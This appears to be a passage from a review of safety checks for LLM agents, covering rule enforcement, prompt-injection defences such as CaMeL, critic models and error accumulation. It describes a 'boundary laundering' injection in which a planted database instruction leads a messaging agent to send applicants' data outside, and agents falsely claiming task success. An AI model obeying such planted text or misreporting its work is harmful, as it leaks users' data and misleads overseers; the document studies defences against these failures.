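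Kamath and colleagues tested this on simulated customer service. In 17 shop tasks where the user wanted something the policy forbids, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the harmful request in five without Agent-C and in none with it. On 115 ordinary shop tasks, Agent-C raised the share of runs that followed the policy from 93.0% to 100%, and the share that also completed the task from 76.5% to 80.5%. The gains were larger for a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, which followed the policy in only 37.7% of ordinary shop runs without enforcement. AgentSpec rules for the same policy raised this to 84.1%, and Agent-C raised it to 100%, but runs with Agent-C took 44% longer on average than runs without enforcement.

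The design almost guarantees the 100% figure, because the software blocks any call that breaks a rule. The figure does not show that the rules cover the whole policy. The shop's policy allows refunds to an existing gift card in the customer's account, but the published rule accepts any payment identifier containing "gift_card". On its own, that rule would allow a refund to a stranger's gift card. About one in five ordinary tasks also still failed, so following every rule does not ensure that an agent does its job well.

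VeriGuard has a model write the policy as a Python function, together with conditions that must hold before and after it runs. A program verifier then tries to prove that the function meets those conditions. On a benchmark of attacks against agents, an average of 51.9% of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded without a defence, and none succeeded with VeriGuard. A simpler defence, in which a model judged whether each action followed the policy, also stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 40.2% of its tasks, compared with 63.3% under VeriGuard. VeriGuard also made every access decision correctly in a test on intensive-care databases, where a person's role determines which patient data they may see.

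VeriGuard's results depended heavily on how it responded to a violation. When it ended the whole task, the agent completed nothing. When it only told the agent which rule it had broken and asked for a new plan, 11.9% of attacks succeeded. Blocking the offending call and also asking for a new plan worked best. Some models still completed fewer tasks under attack. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 99.8% of tasks without an attack and 85.1% under attack with VeriGuard in place.

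Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that a person must confirm that the conditions match what the user meant. The proof also does not cover the step in which a model fills in the function's inputs at run time. If the model enters a refund rate of 15% and no earlier refund, a provably correct function will approve the 45-euro payment.

ShieldAgent is meant for companies whose policies fill long documents. A model extracts rules from these documents, and the system weights each one because some may be wrong or less important. It then compares how well the situation fits the rules with and without the proposed action, and allows the action if the difference exceeds a set threshold. Chen and colleagues report that it detected 90.1% of violated rules, with a false-alarm rate of 4.8%.

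### Permitted steps that together break a policy

Suppose the shop allows its agent to pay up to 50 euros at a time without approval. A customer keeps complaining, and the agent pays 40 euros three times for the same order. Each payment is within the limit, so a rule that checks each call separately allows all three, and the customer receives 120 euros.

A better rule would add the new payment to everything the shop has already refunded on that order and compare the total with what it owes. Agent-C could enforce this if the payment tool reported the running total. But Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes the tool's data during the check. If two agents handle complaints about the 300-euro order at the same moment, both may read that the shop has refunded 12 euros, and both may pay 18. The customer then gets 12 + 18 + 18 = 48 euros instead of 30. To prevent this, the payment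 system itself has to check the total and make the payment in one indivisible step.

Combinations of calls can also involve different tools. An agent may be allowed to look up a customer's address and to e-mail a supplier, but not to send the address to the supplier. Enforcing this restriction requires software that tracks where the contents of the e-mail came from.

Some facts are unavailable to any rule that sees only the request and the proposed call. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that safety depends on information that becomes available at different times. A company knows its policies before the agent acts, a robot learns whether a room is free only when its sensors report, and problems with its movement appear only while it moves. They propose a separate check at each stage, linked by probabilistic contracts, and class all four rule systems as covering only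 the policy stage. That classification seems too strict for AgentSpec, whose driving rules respond to sensor readings such as a vehicle less than 10 metres ahead, but it fairly describes a rule that approves "put the box on table 2" without any recent observation of the table.

### Trial runs and irreversible actions

Software can sometimes test an action before carrying it out. It might show the amount and recipient of a payment without sending it, or run a database change on a copy. This can reveal unexpected effects, such as a clean-up command deleting thousands of files. Another approach is to have a model predict the outcome. Wang and colleagues note that such systems can identify risks but cannot stop the action.

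A trial run also misses whatever the simulation leaves out. In *Agentic AI for Robot Control*, Lima, Vinci and colleagues (2026) provide a simulator for one of their robots, but it does not reproduce the effects of real hardware. When the physical robot grasped a bleach bottle, a cable mounted on its arm pulled too tight and triggered the emergency stop. A successful run in that simulator would not have ruled out this failure.

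Since no trial is complete, irreversible actions need extra protection. The simplest measure is often to make the action reversible for a while, by saving an e-mail as a draft, scheduling a payment for the next day or moving files to a recycle bin. Where this is impossible, the agent can do all the reversible work first, so that anything it discovers during that work can still change the decision. A tool that takes irreversible actions should also have its own permission, and a company may want a person to approve each use.

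### Status messages and repeated actions

Once an action has run, the agent depends on the tool to report what happened. Lima and colleagues studied this on two robots, one that moves objects between tables indoors and one, tested only in simulation, that inspects plants outdoors. One model planned and carried out the tasks by calling skills such as "navigate", "pick" and "place", and a second model checked whether the first had made a genuine attempt. Each skill returned a short text reporting success or the reason for failure, such as an unreachable position.

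The researchers consider these messages critical because without them the model may give a plausible but wrong cause. If a robot cannot reach a screwdriver and the tool reports only "failed", the model might wrongly infer that the screwdriver is gone and send the robot to search the other tables. Its explanation would also mislead anyone who later read the trace.

A report can also be correct when the tool sends it and wrong by the time the agent uses it. In a long task, the indoor robot put a box on a table without looking at the table again. There was still enough space, so nothing went wrong. In a simpler task, the robot also sometimes put objects down without checking for free space. The instructions told the model to refresh its information after acting, and the researchers often had to repeat safety constraints in several places, but the model still occasionally broke them. A more dependable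 solution would be a "place" skill that runs only after a recent observation of the table.

Another problem was that the system checked for events, such as a low battery, only between actions. If the outdoor robot's battery ran low just after it set off, it could keep driving away from its charger until it reached its destination. To react sooner, the robot would need skills that software can interrupt, or journeys divided into shorter segments. The study shows how these failures happen, but it reports no success rates, so it doesn't establish how often they do.

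The hardest case is when no reliable report arrives at all. Suppose the shop sends a payment and the connection drops. The bank may have made the payment or it may not, and the agent sees the same thing either way. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *ADF-EA*, prove that if nothing further can distinguish the two cases, no system can guarantee all of the following:

- it never reports an unfinished task as complete
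- it never performs the action twice
- it always completes the task in the end

If the payment failed, the agent must retry at some point to complete the task. But it has the same information if the payment succeeded, so it will retry then too and pay the customer twice. An agent that never retries avoids this, but it leaves the customer unpaid if the first attempt failed.

The solution has to come from outside the agent. The shop can look up the payment in the bank's records or attach an idempotency key, which is a unique label for the intended payment. If the bank makes only one payment per key, resending the request won't cause a second payment. Every retry must use the same key. If a planner responds to the failure by creating a new subtask with a new key, the bank could pay twice.

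ADF-EA, a system from Huawei, keeps a record of unresolved actions that persists when the plan changes. The system may retry an action if an observation shows that it failed. If the action worked but something later undid its effect, such as someone closing a cabinet that the robot had opened, the system may restore the effect. If the outcome is unknown, it may only look again or stop. If the effect is still in place, it does not repeat the action.

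In 17 simulated situations, most of them with faults such as missing or outdated evidence, ADF-EA made no improper repeats. An agent that called the tools directly made 10, and two published checking methods made 7 and 11. ADF-EA also finished the task in all 14 situations where that was possible. However, Li and colleagues designed the test and rebuilt the two competing methods themselves, and their simulator did not recognise idempotency keys, which one of those methods uses.

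Requiring confirmation before the next action can leave a task unfinished if the confirmation never arrives. In three simulated household tasks, a robot put an object into a container but received no confirmation. ADF-EA correctly blocked all four attempts to repeat the action, because the object was already inside. But it also did not let the robot close the container, so all three tasks remained unfinished.

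### Instructions inside tool results

If a tool result contains text that looks like an instruction, the model may follow it, because instructions and data both reach the model as text. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection when an outsider plants the text in a web page, e-mail, database record or other source the agent will read.

In a composed agent, a component with few permissions may read untrusted text and pass it to a component with more. For example, the refund agent's planner reads complaints but cannot make payments. If it copies part of a complaint into its instructions to the executor, the executor cannot tell the customer's words from the planner's.

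Developers can train models to ignore such text, filter it out or mark it as untrusted. These measures help, but they rely on the model behaving as intended, which they cannot guarantee. CaMeL, a 2025 design, instead separates instructions from data. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains, one model sees only the user's request and writes the plan, while another processes untrusted text without access to tools. The plan is a program. A special interpreter runs it, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks security policies before each tool call.

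For a complaint, the planning model might write a program that looks up the order, has the other model extract the delivery date from the complaint, calculates the refund and pays it. A hostile complaint could lead to a false date but could not add a second payment, because the program already fixes which calls are possible. The policies are meant to limit the damage from false values, for example by letting private data go only to people with a right to see it. ROPE, another defence that *AutoDojo* describes, blocks a call if a sensitive value, such as a payment recipient, comes from untrusted content rather than the user. This is safe, but a strict version would also stop an agent from paying an invoice to the account printed on it.

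CaMeL's main test was AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 629 injection tasks in banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack, according to *AgentSys* (2026). CaMeL prevented nearly all the attacks while keeping task performance comparable. But it was designed for a single agent, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found that using CaMeL to protect each agent in a team does not protect the team as a whole.

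Researchers built a team with an orchestrator, an agent that could read a database and an agent that could send messages. They planted an instruction in the database. The user wanted a summary of job applicants sent to a colleague. The database agent and the orchestrator both followed their programs, but the orchestrator included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, whose planning model treated the whole request as trusted. The messaging agent then also sent the applicants' data to an outside address.

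The researchers call this "boundary laundering" because data that one agent treats as untrusted becomes a trusted instruction for the next. They also show that if each agent in a hierarchy of two or more has only its own protection, and any of the hierarchy's tools returns untrusted data, the hierarchy cannot guarantee that this data won't affect its choice of actions. The result requires only mild assumptions about what users can ask for.

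Multi-CaMeL gives agents two channels, one for instructions and one for data that the receiving agent's planning model cannot read. Information about where the data came from travels with it. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Protecting each agent therefore achieved almost all of the measured improvement, and the second channel matters mainly against an attacker who targets the handoff. The tests used no security policies, so they measured whether attackers could change which actions the agents took, but not whether attackers could insert false values into a legitimate plan.

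Multi-CaMeL also reduced how many tasks the agents completed, though the loss tended to be smaller for more capable models and was modest for the strongest. Some loss is hard to avoid because the planning model has to anticipate every case without reading the data. If a complaint is about a damaged item and the program covers only late deliveries, the agent cannot simply add a step. Another limitation, which *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out, is that CaMeL's programs use a restricted form of Python, whose flexible data types and error handling make it hard to prove in advance where information can flow.

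The least favourable results come from agents that write shell commands, as many programming agents do. *INFUSE* (2026), a prompt-injection benchmark, adapted CaMeL's approach and Progent to such agents, and neither measurably improved security. With Progent, three of the four models with usable measurements also completed 64–75% fewer useful tasks. These findings apply only to the adapted versions. A likely reason for the poor results is that a single shell command can read, change and send data at once, so there is no short list of actions on which to base a plan or policy. Separating instructions from data is therefore more promising for an agent with a few well-defined tools, like the shop's, than for one with access to a shell.

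## The critic: when a second model catches the error

Fixed rules can check an amount, a permission or the order of tool calls, but not whether a photograph shows a damaged parcel, a report supports its conclusions or an informal proof is sound. Composed agents leave these judgements to a critic, usually another language model, which also makes mistakes. The critic's value depends largely on whether it makes the same mistakes as the component it checks.

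### What a critic sees and what it returns

A critic can only find errors that are visible in its input. To catch both mistakes behind the 45-euro payment, the refund agent's critic would have needed the order record and its own access to the current policy. Reviewers inside agent teams had a similar problem when each saw only one module.

In *CAST*, Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a critic for customer-service agents. The critic receives the conversation so far, the latest tool result, the proposed action, the available tools and the company's rules. It checks for unsupported claims or values, broken rules and wrongly chosen tools, then returns a verdict with a written reason. If the critic rejects the action, the agent uses the reason to revise the action before anything runs.

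A critic that reviews finished work may instead return a list of suspected errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, asked reviewing models to give each error's location, type and severity, and to suggest a correction. The severity labels were a weak guide to which errors were real. Reviewing models from other developers rated 70% of their correct findings major or critical, but also 55% of their false alarms.

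Withholding information from the critic sometimes helps. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, studied a system in which two models propose quotations for or against a claim. Ordinary code checks that each quotation appears in the cited source. An auditing model then reads the quotation without knowing which side it is meant to support, because models tend to favour a judgement they have already seen. The quotation counts only if the auditor and the proposer agree on which side it supports.

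The critic should also start in a new session. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models rate actions either in a fresh conversation or in the conversation where they had just taken those actions. In a test on code patches, fresh-conversation ratings ranked a working patch above a faulty one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the model rated its patch in the next turn and 89% in the same response. In another test, the shared conversation made a model five times more likely to approve code that followed a planted malicious instruction. Merely telling a model that it had written the code had little effect. The bias was weak or absent for work by others, so a company that tests its critic on stored examples may overestimate how well the critic will judge its own actions.

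A critic that runs on the same model as the executor can still be useful. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists several reasons: the critic can compare several attempts at the same task, concentrate on one claim, look up a source or repeat a calculation, and use a checklist built from earlier failures. These give the critic information or a focus that the executor lacked.

### Combining several verdicts

A designer who uses more than one critic has to decide how many objections block an output. Kadaboina (2026), in *Pramāṇa*, tested three such rules with a panel of three Claude models on 100 programs with deliberately introduced bugs and 100 reference solutions.

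| Objections needed to reject | Faulty programs rejected | Reference solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 88% | 10% |
| Two of three | 98% | 27% |
| Any one | 99% | 54% |

The last column overstates the false alarms, because some reference solutions had real defects. The pilot was also small and reused some of the problems used to select the prompts. Even so, a rule that makes rejection easier clearly catches more errors but also blocks more good work.

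Kadaboina also called one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, three times with its random variation turned off. The three verdicts were always identical, so every rule gave the same result and the extra calls added cost but no information.

### The errors that remain

A simple model shows how much additional critics can help. Suppose a component's output is wrong with probability p. A share s of these errors is undetectable by any critic of the kind in use, because the critics lack the same information or have the same blind spot. Each critic detects any other error with probability d, independently of the other critics, and one objection blocks the output.

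The invisible errors all get through, which contributes ps. The visible errors make up p(1 − s). Each gets past one critic with probability 1 − d, and past k critics with probability (1 − d)^k. The total is therefore:

remaining error = p[s + (1 − s)(1 − d)^k]

With p = 0.10 and d = 0.8, the results are:

| Share of invisible errors | One critic | Two critics | Limit with many critics |
|---|---|---|---|
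| s = 0 | 2% | 0.4% | 0% |
| s = 0.3 | 4.4% | 3.3% | 3% |

The 3.3% comes from 0.10 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2²) = 0.0328. The second critic removes four-fifths of the errors the first one missed if none are invisible, but only about a quarter if 30% are. With 30% invisible, no number of critics can bring the error rate below 3%.

Testing one critic alone doesn't reveal s. Suppose a company plants errors and its critic catches 80% of them. That critic leaves an error rate of 2%, whatever the reason for the misses. If the misses are random, a second critic that is equally good lowers the rate to 0.4%. If half of the misses are invisible to both critics, then s = 0.1, d = 0.8/0.9 ≈ 0.89, and the second critic lowers the rate only to 1.1%. If all of them are invisible to both, the rate stays at 2%. The company can find out which case applies only by testing the critics together and counting the errors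 that all of them miss.

Real errors don't divide neatly into visible and invisible ones, and the formula assumes that the system corrects or withholds whatever a critic blocks. The formula is still useful for deciding what to improve. Once s accounts for most of the remaining error, giving the critic better information will help more than adding another critic with the same information.

### What false alarms cost

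Suppose the shop handles 10,000 refunds a month, 1,000 of them wrong, with d = 0.8 and s = 0.3. Each critic also flags 5% of correct refunds, independently of the others.

| Critics | Wrong refunds paid | Correct refunds held up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0 |
| One | 440 | 450 |
| Two | 328 | 878 |

The second critic stops 112 more wrong refunds and delays about 430 more correct ones. Even with one critic, 450 of the 1,010 objections are false alarms. If a person must review each objection, the shop can work out whether that review is worth paying for.

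False alarms can do more harm when the agent tries to repair whatever the critic rejects. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for when to stop repairing. Let b be the probability that the current plan is already correct, α the probability that a repair fixes a bad plan, and β the probability that a repair spoils a good one. The expected gain from one more repair is (1 − b)α − bβ, which is positive only while b is below α/(α + β).

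If repairs fix 60% of bad plans (α = 0.6) and spoil 20% of good ones (β = 0.2), the threshold is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75, and repair helps only plans less likely than that to be correct. Repairing a plan that is 90% likely to be correct would lower that chance by 12 percentage points, since 0.1 × 0.6 − 0.9 × 0.2 = −0.12. In some of the repair sequences that Wu and colleagues measured, β was close to 0.94, so repairs ruined nearly every good plan. In a stress test on school mathematics problems, accuracy was 60.6 percentage points higher with their stopping rule than with five compulsory rounds of repair. The gain was this large because the repairs in that test were so damaging. Using the rule requires estimating α and β from labelled examples of the task.

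Some false alarms occur because the critic doesn't see the evidence of success. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that judges rejected some successful phone tasks because they relied too much on the last screenshot, or because a change, such as deleting an item from a database, didn't appear on screen.

### How often models share mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same developer agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. A model that judges answers by comparing them with its own will approve a wrong answer it would have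 given itself. The judges in this study consistently overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves.

Panels of judges show a similar pattern, although checking an answer is a different task from producing one. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. The paper estimates how many independent judges the panel was worth as k/[1 + (k − 1)φ], where k is the number of judges and φ is the average pairwise correlation of their errors. With φ = 0.391, nine judges are worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be worth no more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

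The majority vote of the nine-judge panel was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. Keeping only the best judge from each model family didn't help, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

Kohli's counts also show what would happen if the best judge, Qwen3-32B, did the work and the other eight acted as critics, each objecting to any answer that differed from its own. If one objection were enough to block an answer, the panel would have missed 29 of Qwen3-32B's 282 errors, about 10%, but it would also have blocked 428 of its 718 correct answers, about 60%. The items are harder than many checks in practice, since two-thirds of them were sentences on which people disagreed to a medium or high degree.

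More elaborate voting methods help only to a limited extent. Kohli tried weighting the judges by accuracy and estimating their individual error patterns, and the stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) improved on majority voting by giving less weight to models that tend to err together, but weighting cannot help when none of the models judged correctly.

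Pavlíček and colleagues tested whether an auditor from another model family makes more independent errors, using 300 fact-checking claims and giving every model the same evidence. Replacing a Qwen auditor with a similarly sized one from Google's Gemma family didn't make the system's errors more independent. When each judged alone, the two models were both wrong on 124 claims and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. Two Qwen models of different sizes were both wrong on 88 claims and gave the same wrong verdict on 65. Family was therefore a poor guide to independence here, and the researchers recommend choosing an auditor by how it judges similar evidence.

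### Cross-model review with planted errors

Song tested cross-model review on 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts. According to the run logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all 30 and then planted five errors in each, 150 in total. The experiment had ten review conditions and 900 sessions. Claude reviewed its own work in the same conversation or a new one. Three models from other developers (GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash) also reviewed Claude's work, with or without the original request.

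Song scored each condition by F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of findings that were correct. Claude scored 28.6% when reviewing in a new session. GPT-5.4 scored 32.3% and Claude reviewing in the same conversation scored 27.1%, but neither differed significantly from the new session. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 24.0% when it saw the request. Only a second review in the same conversation did significantly worse than a new session, at 21.7%.

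The reviewers found partly different errors. In the first run, Claude in a new session found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Both found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85, or 56.7%. They would have found about 96 if their successes had been independent. Two Claude reviews together found significantly fewer errors, 42.7%, than Claude and GPT-5.4 did. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro to this pair as a third reviewer raised the total only to 58.0%.

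This supports pairing Claude with GPT-5.4 over using Claude twice, but it doesn't show that the benefit came from using different models. On the 29 items where the comparison was possible, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76. This difference was not significant, so GPT-5.4 may just have been the better reviewer. Claude did best on code and GPT-5.4 did best on tutorials, though Song did not test these differences for significance.

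The data have serious weaknesses. Song excluded one run of same-conversation reviews because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that created the files, so nobody could confirm that a model had produced those findings. The other Claude review records have no raw output to check against. The 56.7% is also the highest figure from any pairing of runs. Mixed pairs ranged from 44.7% to 56.7%, and pairs of Claude reviews ranged from 30.0% to 42.7%. The program that matched findings to planted errors relied partly on Korean keywords, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in that run were in English, so it may have undercounted Claude's findings. Nobody checked the matches by hand. The study is reasonable evidence that a second reviewer finds additional errors, but weak evidence about how many.

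### Confident reports of failed tasks

A critic can also miss an executor's error because the executor's report misleads it. Advani (2026) studied 9,876 customer-service runs from τ²-bench, a benchmark that checks the final state of a simulated database, in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*. In 616 of the 1,730 failed runs, the agent ended by claiming success, for example by telling a customer about a refund that didn't exist.

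Five models then judged a selection of runs under various instructions. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. No judge exceeded 0.65, even with the full specification of what the agent should have done. The judges gave credit for confident closing messages whether or not the run had succeeded. Removing the closing message helped a little, but the best judge reached only 0.64.

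A simple statistical classifier trained on word patterns in labelled runs scored 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. When each method flagged the 10% of runs it found most suspicious, the classifier caught 72% of the false successes, while the best judge caught 13%. But half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, and its score fell below 0.70 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. An agent could also learn to avoid the word patterns the classifier relies on.

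All five judges date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do better. They also worked only from the record of the run. A critic that can query the database can check whether a refund exists instead of inferring it from the agent's wording, and Advani recommends such direct checks where the stakes are high.

### A proof search in which approval was impossible

Xu, Zheng and Han (2026), in *VIVA LA VIDA*, describe a case in which the rules for combining verdicts mattered more than the critics' skill. Their system searched for a proof about two parties who exchange bits while an adversary erases some of them. The open question was the largest share of erasures that any scheme can survive. Earlier work had built a scheme that survives 3/5 and proved that none survives 2/3.

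One model wrote proof attempts in ordinary mathematical language, not in a form that a proof checker can read. A coordinator sent any attempt presented as complete to three critics, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and all three had to approve it. If a call to a critic failed or returned an unreadable reply, the system recorded "not approved". Another component extracted lemmas (intermediate results) from the attempts and reviews and stored them in a library for later attempts.

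The researchers ran the system three times, with a different model writing the proofs each time, taking 187 hours and costing $5,694 in total. Twelve attempts reached the critics, and none was approved. But 10 of the 36 reviews contained no judgement, because Claude's reply was unreadable in eight cases and the call to Claude failed in two. The system counted each of these as a rejection, so 10 of the 12 attempts could not have been approved, however good the proof was. Nothing alerted the researchers, because the result looked the same as a unanimous rejection.

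In three of the twelve cases, Gemini approved an attempt that GPT-5.4 rejected. Each attempt claimed to solve the problem, and Gemini called one "mathematically rigorous, complete". With Gemini as its only critic, the system would have announced a solution three times. The disagreement between the critics was enough to prevent all three announcements. Claude returned a judgement in only two of the twelve cases, so a missing judgement would also have prevented at least one of the announcements, but only by accident.

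The rejections then affected later work. Every review was an argument against a proof, but the extractor treated reviews like any other source of results and took 24 of the 93 stored lemmas (26%) from them. One of these was a correction of a faulty calculation, stored as an established fact about the problem. Of the 1,469 answers the library returned to later provers, 174 cited at least one lemma from a review. Because all three runs shared one library, nearly all of these answers went to the run in which GPT-5.4 wrote the proofs, although none of its own attempts had reached the critics.

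The study covers one system working on one problem, and twelve cases are too few to estimate how often such failures occur. No expert examined the three proofs that Gemini approved, so the only evidence that the approvals were wrong is GPT-5.4's objections. The study also can't separate the benefit of using a different model from the benefit of getting a second opinion. The 26% measures where the lemmas came from, not how many were wrong. The other 69 came from unverified attempts, and the researchers did not measure whether any lemma harmed later work. But any system that stores "no answer" as "no" could have the same fault.

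### Abstention and rejection

A payment should not go through if the critic has found a problem (a rejection) or reached no verdict (an abstention). After a rejection, the agent should revise its work. If the critic abstained because the call to it failed, the system should retry the call, use another critic or alert a person. Revising the plan without any criticism to address would waste time or damage the plan.

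Missing verdicts matter more when every critic must approve. If each of three critics independently fails to answer 5% of the time, 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3% of outputs will lack at least one verdict, and a system that treats a missing verdict as a rejection will block all of them. Song's data contain the opposite mistake, because 14 failed review calls were counted as reviews with no findings before an audit. An agent that handled failed calls this way would let unchecked work pass.

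Kadaboina proposes recording each outcome as verified, rejected or unverifiable. Xu and colleagues suggest raising an alert as soon as a combined verdict includes an abstention, and labelling any stored statement that comes from a refutation.

Critics may also abstain because the evidence is insufficient. Abstaining is often right, but a critic that abstains too readily is of little use. In the fact-checking study, the larger Qwen model was right on 156 of the 300 claims and the smaller one on 186, mainly because the larger model answered "not enough information" much more often. In one case it declined to confirm that two named men had received prison sentences, because the passage described the crime and the sentence but didn't name the men. This caution was arguably reasonable, but the people who labelled the claim considered the passage sufficient.

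### Training a critic on labelled steps

Saeidi and colleagues found that prompting a general-purpose model to act as critic could make an agent worse. On average, an agent running on Qwen3-32B completed 31.7% of customer-service tasks without a critic and 22.8% with GPT-4.1 as critic. GPT-4.1 objected to about two-thirds of the correct actions, which led the agent to make needless revisions.

The final result of a run is a poor basis for training a critic because it doesn't show which action was wrong. In one study, researchers therefore ran an agent five times on each of 500 retail tasks and had a group of models label every action as valid or not, with a reason. These models could use information the agent didn't have during the run, such as the correct sequence of actions. The critic learned to reproduce their labels and reasons using only what the agent knew at each step.

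The trained critics, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, were much smaller than GPT-4.1, but they detected faulty actions about as well and objected to only 15–18% of correct ones. They hardly changed how often the agent succeeded on a single attempt. The share of tasks the agent completed in all four attempts rose from 11.5% without a critic to 15.9% with the smaller critic and 19.5% with the larger. For a shop that handles the same kind of complaint every day, this consistency may matter more than the success rate on a single attempt.

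The results were less consistent when the researchers also trained the acting model on successful runs that included the critic's feedback. Adding the smaller critic to its trained acting model lowered the share of retail tasks completed in all four attempts from 16.5% to 9.6%. On telecom tasks, the larger critic raised that share from 11.1% to 27.8%, but there were only 18 tasks, so this was an increase from two to five. Models produced the labels, so a critic may learn their mistakes. The critic also judges only whether an action is valid now and doesn't predict its consequences.

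### Tests, proof checkers and records

External checks use ordinary software to compare the work with something outside the language model, so they don't share the model's blind spots. Which check to use depends on what the task provides.

| Check | When it is available | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Program tests | The code runs and the expected results are known | Faults in behaviour that no test covers |
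| Proof checker | The statement and proof are in a formal language | A formal statement that differs from the intended one |
| Record lookup | Software can read the state that the agent was meant to change | A change that happened but wasn't what the user needed |
| Quotation match | The source text is available | A genuine quotation that has no bearing on the claim |
| Model critic | The work is in a form that a model can read | Errors outside its input or within its blind spots |

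*KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes roughly this division for a programming model. Its developers use tests and reference answers for code and mathematics, and model judges with scoring guides for open-ended tasks such as understanding long documents.

External checks such as tests can also miss defects. Kadaboina's panel rejected, by majority vote, 5% of the reference solutions in one programming benchmark and 42% in another. All of these programs had passed their tests, but the one person who reviewed the disputed cases found real defects in some from the second benchmark. Running tests and then a critic can catch more errors than either does alone, as long as someone can settle the disagreements.

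The fact-checking system's code can confirm that a quotation is genuine without detecting that it is irrelevant. Pavlíček and colleagues gave the system the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, along with passages written for other claims. One passage mentioned a prank website called React 365. Both proposers quoted it as evidence against the claim, the code confirmed that the quotation was genuine, and the smaller auditor accepted it, so the system declared the claim refuted. In another case the code was too strict. The evidence clearly contradicted a claim about tourism's share of Kenya's economy, and the auditor agreed, but a rule blocked the finding because the claim didn't state a period.

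An external check can also supplement a panel of models, though averages may hide its value. According to *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026), Kohli's measure of independence can overlook a signal that helps in only a few cases, such as those where one vote decides the outcome. For example, a database lookup might agree with the critics on nearly every refund and still be worth keeping for the few where they are evenly split.

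## How errors build up across steps and components

Even a component that rarely makes mistakes will probably make one if it takes enough steps. In the simplest model, each of a run's n steps is correct with probability q, independently of the others, and one uncorrected error ruins the run. Then:

success = qⁿ

If each step independently succeeds 99% of the time, a run of 100 steps succeeds 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37% of the time. If a critic or another check catches four out of five errors and the agent repairs them, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the run's success rate rises to 0.998¹⁰⁰ = 82%.

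| Steps | No errors repaired | Four in five repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 96% |
| 100 | 37% | 82% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 37% |

Repairing four out of five errors lets an agent take about five times as many steps with the same chance of success. To succeed in 99% of 100-step runs, an agent would need to get 99.99% of steps right.

### Where the simple model goes wrong

Errors tend to cluster. Suppose an agent never errs on half of its tasks and gets 2% of steps wrong on the other half. Its average error rate is 1% per step, but it completes (1 + 0.98¹⁰⁰)/2 = 57% of 100-step tasks, compared with 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37% if the error rate were 1% on every task.

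One error can also make later steps wrong even when the agent carries them out correctly. If an agent reads the wrong refund rate at step 50 and uses it through step 100, an evaluator might mark 51 steps as wrong although the agent made only one mistake. Putting the resulting 49% accuracy into the formula would greatly underestimate the agent's reliability. The right value for q is the success rate on steps where every earlier step was correct.

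Other components don't always stop an error from spreading, and discussion between agents can remove a correct answer. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents estimating a probability. The later agents did not check whether the earlier ones had found real evidence, and the final estimate was confident but poorly supported. In another case, agents criticised one another's views until a correct minority view disappeared. These are single cases, so they don't show how often this happens.

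Many errors are harmless or temporary. For example, a programming agent that opens the wrong file can open another. Suppose an agent goes off track with probability 1% at each step and, once off track, has a 20% chance per step of recovering. The chance that it is off track at the end of a run never exceeds 0.01/(0.01 + 0.20) = 4.8%, however long the run. But this limit applies only if the agent can undo the damage, and it can't undo some actions, such as sending an e-mail. For irreversible actions, the simple formula, which assumes no recovery, is much closer to the truth.

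The number of steps isn't fixed either, because errors create extra work. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) cites a study in which failed multi-agent runs on planning tasks averaged 9.4 routing decisions, compared with 7.3 for successful runs. Longer runs may therefore fail more often partly because errors lengthen them.

### Repeating the same task

A company that uses an agent every day also needs to know whether it will succeed again on a task it has already completed. An average success rate doesn't show this, because an agent with an 80% chance of success on every task can have the same average as one that always completes the same 80% of tasks and never completes the rest.

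| Agent | Completes a task in all four attempts | Completes a task in at least one of four |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance on every task | 41% | 99.8% |
| Same 80% of tasks every time | 80% | 80% |

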